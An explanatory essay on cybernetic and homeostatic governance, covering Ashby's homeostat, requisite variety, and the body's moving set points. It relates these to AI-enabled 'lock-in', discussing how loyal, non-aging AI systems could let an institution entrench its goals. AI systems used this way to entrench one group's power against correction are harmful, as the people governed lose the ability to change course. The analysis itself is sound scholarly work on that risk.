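# Cybernetic and Homeostatic Governance and the Question of Lock-In Under Advanced AI

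## What it means to hold a goal fixed while policies change

Homeostatic governance is the idea that a government could regulate a society roughly as a thermostat regulates a room, by changing its policies to keep a chosen condition constant. The idea comes from cybernetics, a field that took shape in the 1940s and studies control and communication in machines, organisms and organizations. It matters more now because advanced AI might do the regulating, and do it well enough to keep that condition constant for a very long time. Some writers on AI call that outcome lock-in and treat it as a possible catastrophe. Others recommend similarly structured institutions as a sensible way to govern under uncertainty.

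### The thermostat

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, describes how a thermostat controls the heating in a house on a cold night. The air outside stays at 50°F, and the thermostat is first set to 55°F. When the room falls slightly below 55°F, the thermostat opens the gas valve, and the furnace adds heat faster than the house loses it. When the room gets slightly too warm, the thermostat shuts the furnace off and the room cools again. At 6 a.m. the setting changes to 65°F, and the furnace heats the room to that temperature, then cycles on and off to keep it there.

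The thermostat's set point is the temperature it steers toward, first 55°F and then 65°F. The heat that leaks out through the walls and roof is a disturbance. Feedback means that the thermostat measures the temperature it affects and uses the measurement to choose its next action. The thermostat and furnace together form a regulator, the part of a system that acts to keep some quantity within limits despite disturbances. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it can change while the goal it serves stays the same. The thermostat has only one policy, which is to burn gas when the room is too cold and stop when it is too warm.

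A car's cruise control shows how much feedback helps. In the textbook's simplified model, a car's speed *y* in miles per hour depends on the throttle angle *u* in degrees and the slope of the road *w* in percent:

*y* = 10*u* − 5*w*

Let *r* be the speed the driver wants. A controller without feedback sets the throttle at *r*/10 and hopes for the best, so *y* = *r* − 5*w*, and a 1 percent hill slows a car from 65 mph to 60. A controller with feedback sets the throttle at 10(*r* − *y*), ten times the gap between the wanted and the actual speed. Putting that into the first equation gives

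*y* = (100*r* − 5*w*)/101

and the same hill now costs about 0.05 mph. There is a price, since the car settles at about 64.4 mph on a level road, and a controller that corrects too strongly can make the system unstable (the squeal of a loudspeaker turned up too high is an instability of this kind). But the controller needs no map of the hills. It only has to measure what they do to the speed.

The driver supplies *r*, and nothing in these equations changes it. The thermostat works the same way. *Reflections on Cybernetics* describes its set temperature as the goal-state that the user desires for the room.

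### A government in a drought

Suppose a country's constitution guarantees regular elections, independent courts and a minimum supply of water to every household. The rains fail for several years, so the government taxes the water that farms use, rations water in cities and requires every new building to have a cistern. When the rains fail again, it doubles the tax, replaces the ration with a market in water permits and rewrites the building rules. After ten years, the government has replaced almost all of the old water law without changing the constitution.

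A governing system's core goal is what it keeps fixed while its policies change. For this government, that is the constitution. A shock is a disturbance large enough that existing policies no longer keep the core goal satisfied. The drought is a shock, but an ordinary dry summer would not be, because existing policies could handle it.

The comparison with the thermostat is imperfect. A thermostat varies its actions under one fixed rule, while the drought government replaces the rules themselves. Ashby's 1948 homeostat, a machine that rewires itself to stay within limits, did the same. Also, no instrument can measure whether a rationing order violates a constitution, so somebody has to judge, and whoever judges has some power over what the goal means. Finally, the people who might want a different constitution live under the government that maintains the current one, whereas the person who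 sets a thermostat is outside the device.

Even so, the government is exercising control in the engineer's sense. According to Stevens's *Control Systems in Engineering, Nature and Society*, the purpose of a control system is to modify how a process behaves without physically modifying the process. Rewriting the water code is control in this sense. Overthrowing the constitution is a different kind of intervention because it destroys the system and rebuilds it.

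Some scholars of AI regulation recommend keeping goals fixed while policies change. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) observe that AI systems, like financial markets or epidemics, can change abruptly and spread damage through connected networks, and that regulators cannot forecast such changes well. They therefore borrow from environmental management and call for institutions that respond to feedback and adapt "while preserving overarching societal goals and values". Their examples only partly fit this description. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, allows regulators to amend certain provisions but does not specify what evidence would lead them to add a system to the list of high-risk uses or remove one. Kolt and colleagues mostly approve of this vagueness, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail.

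They write about people governing AI and take the overarching goals as given. That is reasonable when elections, courts and events can still unsettle those goals, but less clearly so once AI does the governing.

### What used to change institutions

Past governments rarely kept the same aims for long, whatever they wanted. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) sort the causes into four overlapping groups, which do not cover every cause.

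Foreign powers are the most obvious threat to a state's long-term goals. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, after which its government rearmed. A leader's death is another threat, since even a chosen successor may want different things. New technology also shifts values. Agriculture probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Coups and revolutions can also overturn a state's goals, and some succeed only because soldiers join them or stand aside.

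It is uncertain how much each cause mattered. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without aging the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Both could be right if most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, while the few durable regimes change mainly when a leader dies.

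Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, might weaken all four causes. AGI systems need not age, and copies in many places would survive an accident or an assassination. If loyal AI systems replaced soldiers and police, coup plotters could no longer count on their help. A group that already dominated the world would have no foreign rivals and little to fear from new inventions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill adds that disease, floods and droughts have often upended the existing order, and that he expects advanced technology to predict and manage almost any such risk.

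These are claims about what is feasible. Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution, and their case depends on solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but concede they cannot rule out every source of drift.

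A bad enough drought might once have brought down the country's constitution, and the survivors would have written another. If Finnveden and colleagues are even roughly right, the same drought would change only the tax code once a capable AI manages the water. The government's skill at adapting protects its core goal, but it also removes an occasion on which people would have been forced to reconsider that goal. This is not obviously a loss, since famine and invasion are terrible ways to revise a constitution, and Finnveden and colleagues note that some kinds of stability may be crucial to the long-run survival of liberal democracy. But a constitution that AI shields from outside pressure would have to supply every source of change itself, which earlier constitutions did not need to do.

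### Three accounts of lock-in

Whether the drought country is locked in depends on the definition, and the main ones disagree about cases that matter here.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues quote him, as key aspects of a civilization's future becoming "almost impossible to change". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by which aspects of the future get locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a civilization stuck in a terrible form. *What is lock-in*, a survey by the group Formation Research, sets out Ord's three versions of the last category. In the first, hardly anybody wants the world they live in, but they cannot coordinate to change it. In the second, a small group imposes its wishes on everyone else. In the third, people want the world they have but are misguided.

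The word "impossible" in Ord's definition leaves unclear who is unable to make the change. Suppose an AI guards the constitution and has the power to amend it, but its designers built it never to want to. In one sense the change is easy. Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's definition for this reason, and MacAskill similarly objects that it leaves out rulers who could change their minds but won't.

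Their own definition uses probability instead of ability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial chance afterward. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours but still cannot predict the weather. In an invented example, this observer gives the drought country's constitution a 40 percent chance of being in force in a thousand years, with the rest spread over a dozen rivals. Parliament then hands enforcement to an AI, and the chance rises to 97 percent. The handover is a lock-in event even if the water tax changes every spring.

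Finnveden and colleagues admit that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess about society from a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind but has reflected so much that it is unlikely to. Both produce the same fall in uncertainty. This is a serious gap for a self-regulating government, because its defenders would say that it belongs with the thoughtful society.

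In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared society to molten glass that may cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical review, lists his phrase "early plasticity, later rigidity" among the book's contentious claims. By 2025 he found the term "lock-in" awkward. He still uses it, but he prefers "persistent path-dependence", a broader idea that he now treats as central. An effect counts as persistent path-dependence if it could easily have failed to happen, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably changes how valuable we should expect the future to be. He still calls the definition of lock-in by Finnveden and colleagues the best available, but he reads it as describing a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp threshold where lock-in begins.

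One of his examples shows how a society can change constantly and still be locked in. A society might fall into an endless cycle of boom and bust, in which prices, wages and employment never settle. Yet it could not leave the cycle, and its long-run future would be narrower than before the cycle began. On this view, we can learn almost nothing about whether the drought government is locked in from how much legislation it passes.

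Whether a society counts as locked in depends on which feature one asks about. Formation Research's *What is lock-in* counts a feature as locked in if it stays the same, within reasonable error bounds, over a long period. By that test, the drought country's constitution may be locked in even if its tax code is not. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* defines lock-in in terms of "key things about society", such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate, and a new tax on farm water would not count as a change in any of those.

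The three accounts differ most clearly if citizens of the drought country can amend their constitution by an ordinary vote but almost certainly never will. Ord's wording suggests that they are free, while the probability definition suggests that they are locked in. MacAskill would ask how much narrower their future has become and whether it is worse. None of these accounts seems sufficient alone, since it also matters why the citizens never vote for a change.

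### Four questions to ask of any regulator

A furnace, a central bank and a one-party state have little in common, but the same four questions apply to each.

A system meant to hold a goal fixed often holds a measurement that stands in for the goal. A thermostat set to 68°F near a lit fireplace regulates the temperature of only that room, so someone in the study is left uncomfortably cold. Pearson also retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory whose supervisor told him to keep a reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor later found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated. A government that steers by reservoir levels or approval ratings could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

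Systems that hold a goal fixed differ in what they may change to meet it. The thermostat can only turn the furnace on or off. The drought government can change taxes, rations and building rules, but its constitution forbids it to cut off a household's water or cancel an election.

Systems that hold a goal fixed differ in who or what can change it. Anyone who can reach the dial can change an older thermostat's set point. Some newer thermostats learn the set point from residents' habits, so the machine partly determines it. For institutions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it may be good to be stable against everything except a few "endorsed sources of change", such as democratic voting or moral reflection, through which the designers intend the goals to be changeable. But a formal route for change may not be enough. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes a dictatorship that needs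 no surveillance because its designers created a population that endorses it, so elections there would change nothing.

A goal can stay fixed even when a system can no longer meet it. If a furnace can't produce as much heat as the house loses on the coldest day of the year, it burns constantly while the room gets colder, but the set point doesn't change. An institution with several goals may have to abandon one of them. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution whose goals are to keep power, obey its population and interfere little with what that population believes. If a new technology leads people to want a different government, the institution can step down, ignore them, or start to manage their beliefs.

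## Ashby's homeostat, a machine that rewires itself to stay within limits

If an electrician wires a thermostat backward, the furnace comes on when the room is too warm and makes it even hotter. The thermostat can't correct the mistake. In 1948 W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, finished a machine that could correct mistakes of this kind, which he called the homeostat. It changed its own connections, more or less at random, until it reached a set that worked.

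In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) explains that he built the homeostat because he wanted to know what kind of mechanism could change its own behavior for the better. His example is a kitten, whose brain he took to be such a mechanism. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it or dab at it with a paw. Later, the kitten sits where the fire warms it without burning it.

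### Four needles and four switches

The homeostat had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet and a needle that showed how far the magnet had swung from its central position. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage in the wire depended on the magnet's position. A valve turned that voltage into a current proportional to the swing. Each unit sent its current through coils that pushed on its own magnet and those of the other three units. When one magnet moved, the others moved too, and their currents then acted on the first.

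Each incoming current passed through two controls before reaching its coil. One set the direction of the push and the other set how much of the current got through. Ashby could adjust both by hand or let a stepping switch on each unit set them. Each switch had 25 positions, and each position connected components whose values Ashby had taken from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

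Each unit also had a relay, which closed when the needle swung about 45 degrees from the center. While the relay stayed closed, the switch moved to a new position every two or three seconds. When the needle came back, the switch stopped where it was.

### The equation of motion

Let *x*₁ to *x*₄ be the angles of the four needles. For the first needle, Ashby's equation is

*m* d²*x*₁/d*t*² = −*k* d*x*₁/d*t* + *l*(*p* − *q*)(*a*₁₁*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂ + *a*₁₃*x*₃ + *a*₁₄*x*₄)

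and the other three have the same form. Here *m* is the magnet's inertia, *k* is the friction of the water, *p* and *q* are the voltages at the two ends of the trough, and *l* depends on the valve. The *a*'s are the connections. For example, *a*₁₂ gives the strength and direction of the second needle's push on the first, on a scale from −1 to 1, and *a*₁₁ is the first needle's push on itself.

Dividing by *m* and writing *h* = *l*(*p* − *q*)/*m* and *j* = *k*/*m* gives

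d²*x*₁/d*t*² = *h*(*a*₁₁*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂ + *a*₁₃*x*₃ + *a*₁₄*x*₄) − *j* d*x*₁/d*t*

where *h* measures how strongly the currents push and *j* measures the drag. If the magnet is light and the drag is heavy, the needle reaches its speed almost at once. With a suitable unit of time, the equation then shrinks to

d*x*₁/d*t* = *a*₁₁*x*₁ + *a*₁₂*x*₂ + *a*₁₃*x*₃ + *a*₁₄*x*₄

With a single unit, this is d*x*/d*t* = *ax*. If *a* is negative, the needle returns to the center after a push, and if *a* is positive, it moves away from the center faster and faster.

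Suppose, as an invented example, that two units are connected and each needle pulls itself back toward the center with strength 0.2. The needles settle only if the product of the two connection strengths, *a*₁₂ × *a*₂₁, is less than 0.2², or 0.04. With *a*₁₂ = 0.5 and *a*₂₁ = −0.5, the product is −0.25, so they settle. Reversing the first connection makes the product 0.25, and both needles move away from the center. Reversing the second connection as well brings the product back to −0.25, and they settle again. The effect of each connection depends on the other, so a designer cannot fix a large system by inspecting its parts one at a time.

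### Two feedback loops

Ashby's theory rests on essential variables, quantities that must stay within limits for a system to survive. *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006) gives body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake as examples. In the homeostat, the angles of the four needles are the essential variables.

In the 1960 edition of his book, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* excerpts, Ashby describes two feedback loops that run at different speeds. For the kitten, they would work like this:

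1. The kitten moves, the heat on its skin changes, and the change affects its next movement. This is the fast loop, and it runs all the time.
2. While the kitten's essential variables stay within their limits, its way of reacting to heat stays the same.
3. If one of them leaves its limits, the slow loop acts. It alters the parameters of the fast loop, which determine how the kitten reacts to heat.
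4. The fast loop runs for a while with the new parameters. If the variable returns to its limits, the parameters stay as they are. If not, the slow loop alters them again.

Ashby called a system with this ability ultrastable. He compared it with an automatic pilot, which keeps a plane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings. If a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse, the automatic pilot makes every roll worse until the plane rolls over. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed the limit, its switches would step through settings until one brought the plane level again.

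The drought government has something like both loops. Its officials set the ration each week based on reservoir levels, and parliament replaces the rationing law when households still run out of water. But parliament can ask why the old law failed, whereas the homeostat's slow loop carries only the information that a needle has crossed its limit.

### What happened when Ashby interfered

Ashby tested one unit on its own by reversing the connection that pulled its needle to the center. The needle ran past its limit, the switch moved one position, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. With two units, he reversed the first needle's effect on the second, and the switch stepped until the second needle's effect on the first had also reversed, as in the arithmetic above.

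Ashby also tested the machine with a constraint he had not thought of when he built it. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fiber so that they could only move together. The needles swung out of range, the switches stepped to new settings, and the machine settled with the fiber in place. When Ashby removed the fiber, the machine became unstable again, because its new settings worked only with the fiber attached. A government that has adapted for decades to a neighbor's dam might have similar trouble when the dam comes down.

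In another test, he pushed the first needle again and again by the same amount. Whenever the push carried the second needle past its limit, the switch changed the connection between them. After the fourth change, the same push barely moved the second needle, and that setting stayed. A setting lasts only if the responses it produces stay within the limit, so an ultrastable system under repeated shocks tends to drift toward settings in which those shocks have little effect, even if nobody designed it to. This is useful in a regulator, but it also means that shocks would gradually have less effect on a society regulated this way, and Finnveden and colleagues count such jolts among the historical causes of institutional change.

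Ashby listed several serious weaknesses in the homeostat. If one needle position released a spring that dragged all the magnets away from the center, the machine would do nothing to avoid that position, because it reacts only after a needle has crossed a limit. It also needs the right delay between trials, since too short a delay discards good settings before they can work and too long a delay lets a bad setting do damage. It keeps no record of earlier settings, so if it adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it has to start again. (A setting that happens to suit both will survive if the two alternate.) Ashby thought that some of these failures made the machine a better model of the brain, because animals also fail when danger arrives without warning, but these weaknesses are undesirable in a government.

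### How long the search takes

Suppose that a share *p* of all settings is stable and that each trial is independent of the last. The chance that the first trial succeeds is *p*. The chance that the second is the first to succeed is *p*(1 − *p*), and so on. The average number of trials is therefore

*p* + 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² + … = 1/*p*

The homeostat tries combinations of settings at random, taking 2.5 seconds for each. If one in ten of its 390,625 combinations is stable, it needs ten trials on average, or 25 seconds. If only one were stable, the search would take about 11 days on average.

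Governments wait much longer for results. If a new water law takes three years to show whether it works, and one in ten works, random search would need 30 years on average to find one. Legislators do not draft laws at random, so they should find one sooner, but how much sooner depends on what they already know.

The search is harder in larger systems. Two variables that affect themselves and each other at random have only a one in four chance of forming a stable system. Ashby tested larger random systems by hand, and although he said that the results proved little, they suggested that large systems are rarely stable. Finding one setting that suits many environments is just as hard. If a setting has a one in ten chance of suiting each environment, and finding one that suits a single environment takes a second, then finding one that suits three takes about a minute and a half, and finding one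 that suits twenty takes more than three billion centuries.

In Ashby's best-known calculation, each of a system's thousand parts has a one in two chance of becoming stable in any given second. The result depends on whether a part that becomes stable can stay stable while the others are still failing.

| How the parts reach stability | Rule for the average time | Result for 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
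| All in the same second | 1/*p*^*N* | 2^1000 seconds, or about 3 × 10^291 centuries |
| One after another | *N*/*p* | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
| Side by side, independently | roughly 1/*p* | 2 seconds for a typical part, about 11 for the slowest |

(The book prints 8 minutes and half a second for the last two cases, which its own formulas do not give. The contrast is just as stark with the right figures.)

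Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, applied this reasoning to society. An economic problem with a thousand questions and a hundred possible answers to each would take 100^1000 trials to solve by testing every combination. If each question can be settled separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby thought economies would often allow this shortcut, because many of their variables stay constant for long periods and so stop affecting the rest. He conceded that nobody had studied this properly.

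This is a good argument for dividing a government into parts that can revise their own rules. If the water authority, the hospitals and the schools can each keep what works, a failure in one does not force the others to start over. But the argument depends on the parts being separate, and a shared budget or river may connect them. Ashby gives examples of systems that are each stable alone but become unstable when joined.

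He also gives an example that should worry anyone who wants to hold something fixed:

d*x*/d*t* = 6*x* + 5*y* − 10*z*
d*y*/d*t* = −4*x* − 3*y* − *z*
d*z*/d*t* = 4*x* + 2*y* − 6*z*

This system returns to rest after a small push. If someone clamps *z* at zero, *x* and *y* diverge, because the movement of *z* had been holding them back. A government that freezes the price of water may likewise remove the response that kept demand in check. Whether freezing a constitution could do similar damage depends on how much its amendments helped keep the rest of society stable, and the mathematics cannot determine that.

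Ashby proposed a compromise between full connection and full separation, in which the parts of an adaptive system affect each other at some times and not at others. For example, a learner driver swerves when changing gear, while a skilled driver can change gear without moving the wheel.

### Enough responses for the disturbances

A regulator with good wiring can still fail if it has too few possible responses. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) makes this precise with the law of requisite variety. An invented table for the drought country illustrates the law. Each cell gives the outcome of one of three responses to a disturbance in the left column.

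| Disturbance | Ration water | Open the dam gates | Switch to wells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | Safe supply | Empty reservoir | Dry wells |
| Flood | Drowned farmland | Safe supply | Overflowing reservoir |
| Polluted river | Sick households | Poisoned fields downstream | Safe supply |

With all three responses, the government can keep the supply safe every time. If it loses the wells, a polluted river will always cause harm. If it can only ration, each disturbance leads to a different outcome, and the government is not regulating anything.

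If no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, a regulator with *R* responses to *D* disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, even the best regulator leaves at least 4 outcomes. In logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses. The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls this law "a very simple theorem of information theory" with profound consequences. Stafford Beer later built a theory of management on it.

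The condition about repeated outcomes matters in practice because one response can sometimes deal with two disturbances. A cistern, for example, helps a household both in a drought and when the river is polluted. The law also gives only a minimum requirement, since a government may have the right response available and still fail to notice which disturbance it faces.

A government can satisfy the inequality by adding responses, which is what people usually hope AI will help with, or by reducing the number of disturbances, for instance by telling farmers what to plant and forbidding them to move. Both count equally as regulation under Ashby's law, but they affect the people being governed differently.

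### Must a regulator contain a model?

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a paper whose title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System," states its theorem and became a slogan. By "good" they meant that the regulator makes outcomes as predictable as possible without needless complexity.

In the table above, suppose the government responds to drought sometimes by rationing water and sometimes by opening the gates. One disturbance then leads to two outcomes. Always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable, so the best regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes. If two responses lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them. A regulator that is both the best and the simplest therefore follows a fixed rule that assigns one response to each state of the system,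 such as rationing for drought and wells for pollution. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model.

The objection is that such a rule is much less than most people mean by a model. It could be a list on an index card, with no account of rivers or rainfall, and nobody could use it to predict what would happen under a new response. If one response is best in every state, a regulator that always gives that response also satisfies the theorem, so the theorem does not prove that a capable regulator must understand what it regulates. Predictable outcomes also need not be good. A government whose water supply fails every year has predictable results. The mathematics does not set a safe supply as the goal, so somebody has to specify it.

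### Simulations and a robot

Researchers have since tested Ashby's claims in computer simulations. Stefano Franchi's *Homeostats for the 21st Century* (2013) simulated the original machine and found that the claims about adaptation need slight weakening but that the overall results stand. Di Paolo describes a simulated robot that had evolved to approach a light while keeping the activity of its artificial neurons within bounds. When he swapped its left and right sensors, the activity left those bounds and the connections between the neurons began to change. Eventually the robot could approach the light again.

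In *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, Battle built a physical robot with two homeostat units, one for each motor. Four light sensors measured its position relative to a lamp. If the light became too dim or a motor stayed at its maximum, the robot switched to new random connections. Battle let each trial run for three seconds and counted a setting as stable if it lasted a minute.

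The robot found many stable settings. In one, it circled the lamp in reverse about every 6.7 seconds. In many others, it spun on the spot, because staying in one place made it easy to keep its light constant. Battle calls these solutions degenerate and says he was more interested in the moving ones. The spinning robot still met every limit he had set. He wanted it to move around, but he had not made that a limit.

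Some of the robot's connections could not change. Battle set the connection that carried the dim-light warning permanently to full strength, so that the robot could not ignore it. Otherwise the random search might have solved the problem by disconnecting the warning.

### Where the limits come from

Ashby's homeostat had the same kind of protection. It could change the connections between its needles, but no sequence of switch positions could move the limit from 45 degrees to 60. Ashby had chosen the limit, and only someone who opened the machine could alter it. If none of the settings had worked, the switches would have kept stepping without changing the limit.

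In animals, natural selection takes the place of the designer. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* quotes Ashby's 1960 summary, in which a pattern of genes provides the mechanism, which then adapts to whatever environment the animal meets. The limits that trigger a change have to lie inside the limits that kill, or the animal would die before it could adapt. Ashby cites a seven-year-old girl who was born unable to feel pain. Her mother several times smelled burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against the hot stove. The girl could learn, but without pain she had no signal to change what she was doing.

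Di Paolo asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without causing death, and in what sense it is essential if it can. The best reply seems to be that an ultrastable system responds to a warning threshold, which something else has set at a useful level. In the homeostat, crossing the threshold doesn't even signal danger, because a needle stuck at 60 degrees does the machine no harm, and the needles matter only because Ashby decided they should.

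Franchi concludes that Ashby's picture makes life "heteronomous", or ruled from outside, because an animal adapts to its surroundings in every aspect of its life. The rival theory of autopoiesis holds that living things continually produce and maintain themselves. *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology* (Bich and Arnellos, 2012) argues that this theory's assumptions are often incompatible with Ashby's. The commentary *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive* accepts Franchi's reading of Ashby but rejects the picture of life it describes, arguing that living beings actively pursue goals. Another commentary, *Interpreting Ashby*, replies that Franchi's reading fits only the second edition of *Design for a Brain* and that the first edition allows the opposite reading. Franchi's *Author's Response* says that his proposal explores what a heteronomous life would be like and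 does not claim that all life is heteronomous.

The dispute about animals remains open, but external rule is a fair description of the machine. It also describes the social regulator that Ashby proposed in 1956. People would first choose limits, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would then search for an organization of society that stayed within them. Later cyberneticians asked who gets to choose the limits. The machine may change anything the limits don't cover, so it could settle on a society without elections if unemployment, violent crime and family income stayed within the limits.

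## The human body: constant values and moving set points

Animals move some of their own limits, which Ashby's homeostat could not do. A healthy person's temperature is about a degree higher in the late afternoon than before dawn, and blood pressure starts to rise before a run begins. Physiologists have long disagreed about how much a body keeps constant. Their disagreement matters for a government that copied the body, because such a government might have to change its targets as well as its policies.

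### From Bernard to Cannon

The French physiologist Claude Bernard (1813–1878) held that an animal lives in two environments: its surroundings and the internal fluid, mainly blood plasma and lymph, that bathes its tissues. In an 1878 book he called the fixity of this internal environment the condition of a free and independent life. As Billman points out in *Homeostasis* (2020), Bernard meant that an animal needs this stability before it can be independent. A lizard slows down on a cold morning, but a bird can keep hunting because its tissues stay warm.

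The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the term "homeostasis" in 1926 for the process of keeping internal conditions nearly constant by correcting deviations. For the first half of the word, he chose the Greek for "similar" over the Greek for "same". In *The Wisdom of the Body*, his 1932 book for general readers, he wrote that the word does not imply "something set and immobile, a stagnation".

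Cannon's own example was blood sugar. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) reproduces the figures he gave in 1929, in milligrams of glucose per deciliter of blood.

| Blood glucose | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 180 | Glucose overflows into the kidneys |
| 130 to 180 | Loose tissue soaks up some glucose, and the liver and muscles store more as glycogen |
| 70 to 130 | Ordinary variation |
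| 45 to 70 | The liver turns glycogen back into glucose |
| Below 45 | Serious symptoms appear |

After a large meal, glucose enters the blood faster than the body burns it. Some of the surplus seeps into the loose tissue under the skin and around the muscles, and returns when blood glucose drops. The liver and muscles convert more of it into glycogen, a storage form of sugar. Between meals, the liver turns its glycogen back into glucose. Muscles break their glycogen down into lactic acid, which the blood carries to the liver, and the liver can turn it back into glycogen.

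Blood glucose is an essential variable in Ashby's sense, and Cannon's scheme keeps it within a range rather than comparing it with a single correct value. Any level from 70 to 130 is normal, and Cannon called the range from 45 to 70 a margin of safety. This kind of regulation is fairly slow. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction* (2026), a proposal for teaching physiology, gives the timescale of ordinary homeostatic feedback as minutes to hours and that of protective reflexes as milliseconds to seconds.

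The baroreflex steadies blood pressure from one heartbeat to the next. Nerve endings in the aorta and in the carotid arteries of the neck fire faster when rising pressure stretches their walls. These signals cause the brainstem to slow the heart and let blood vessels widen, which lowers the pressure. When pressure drops, as it can when someone stands up quickly, the nerve endings fire less, and the brainstem speeds up the heart and narrows the vessels.

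These nerve endings respond to stretch, not to pressure itself. *Endovascular Baroreflex Amplification for Resistant Hypertension* describes an experiment in which researchers encased part of a carotid artery in rigid plaster. When they raised the pressure, the nerves did not change their firing, because the wall could not stretch.

### Set points that move

During a fever, the body still controls its temperature, but around a higher set point. The evidence is that a person whose fever is starting shivers and reaches for a blanket at 37°C. If the controls had simply failed, the body would not work to get hotter.

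A rule for temperature control that the physiologist H. T. Hammel published in 1965 shows what changes:

*R* − *R*₀ = *α*(*T* − *T*ₛ)

Here *R* is the rate at which the body produces heat, *R*₀ is the rate at rest, *T* is the measured temperature and *T*ₛ is the set point. The constant *α* is the strength of the response, and it is negative because the body makes more heat when it is too cold. Suppose, for illustration, that *α* is −40 watts per degree. When the temperature and set point are both 37°C, the body produces no extra heat. If an infection moves the set point to 39°C, the body at 37°C produces −40 × (37 − 39) = 80 extra watts. The extra heat production stops when the body reaches 39°C. When the fever breaks, the set point returns to 37°C and *T* − *T*ₛ becomes positive, so the person sweats.

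Biologists think a fever makes the body less hospitable to the infecting microbe. Bechtel and Bich note that a temperature increase of 1 or 2 degrees helps an animal fight an infection, but one of 4 or 5 degrees does not. Cannon warned that a temperature that stays at 42 or 43°C damages proteins in nerve cells.

A hibernating mammal still regulates its temperature, but around a lower set point. The biologist Nicholas Mrosovsky showed this in 1971, whereas Bernard had thought that the animal lost control of its temperature. It warms itself from time to time to get rid of wastes such as urea. Mrosovsky later proposed the word rheostasis for such changes in set point, after the rheostat, an electrical device with an adjustable setting.

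Exercise raises the set point for blood pressure. Researchers have measured this by applying suction and pressure to volunteers' necks, which changes the stretch in the carotid arteries. *A century of exercise physiology* reports that during exercise the baroreflex operates around a higher pressure but keeps its full strength. According to *Cardiovascular Reflexes*, signals from the working muscles and from the part of the brain that commands movement cause the shift. Without this shift, the reflex would resist the higher pressure that exercise requires.

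Some physiologists object to the term "set point" because nobody has found a part of the brain that stores a target of 37°C and compares the body's temperature with it, as a thermostat would. Andrej Romanovsky prefers "balance point", meaning the temperature at which many separate responses, such as sweating and shivering, offset each other. His objection doesn't affect the evidence from fever, because the balance point also moves. But it suggests that a written constitution could be a poor guide to what a government holds fixed. If the courts, the budget and the civil service all push toward one outcome, amending a single clause may not change that outcome.

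### High blood pressure

The baroreflex's set point can also rise when nothing requires it. *Silent Effects of High Salt* (2025) describes one way this happens. A person who eats too much salt for years retains more fluid, which raises arterial pressure. The nerve endings gradually adapt and fire less at the raised pressure, so the brainstem responds to it less and less. The raised pressure becomes the new set point, and the reflex then resists a return to the earlier, healthier level.

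*A computational analysis of the long-term regulation of arterial pressure* suggests that the order can be reversed. In its computer model, stiffening only the aorta and carotid arteries, as happens with age, was enough to produce high blood pressure even with normal kidneys. A stiffer wall stretches less, as with a mild version of the plaster cast, so the nerve endings need more pressure to fire at the same rate. The regulator then keeps the signal near its usual level while the pressure rises.

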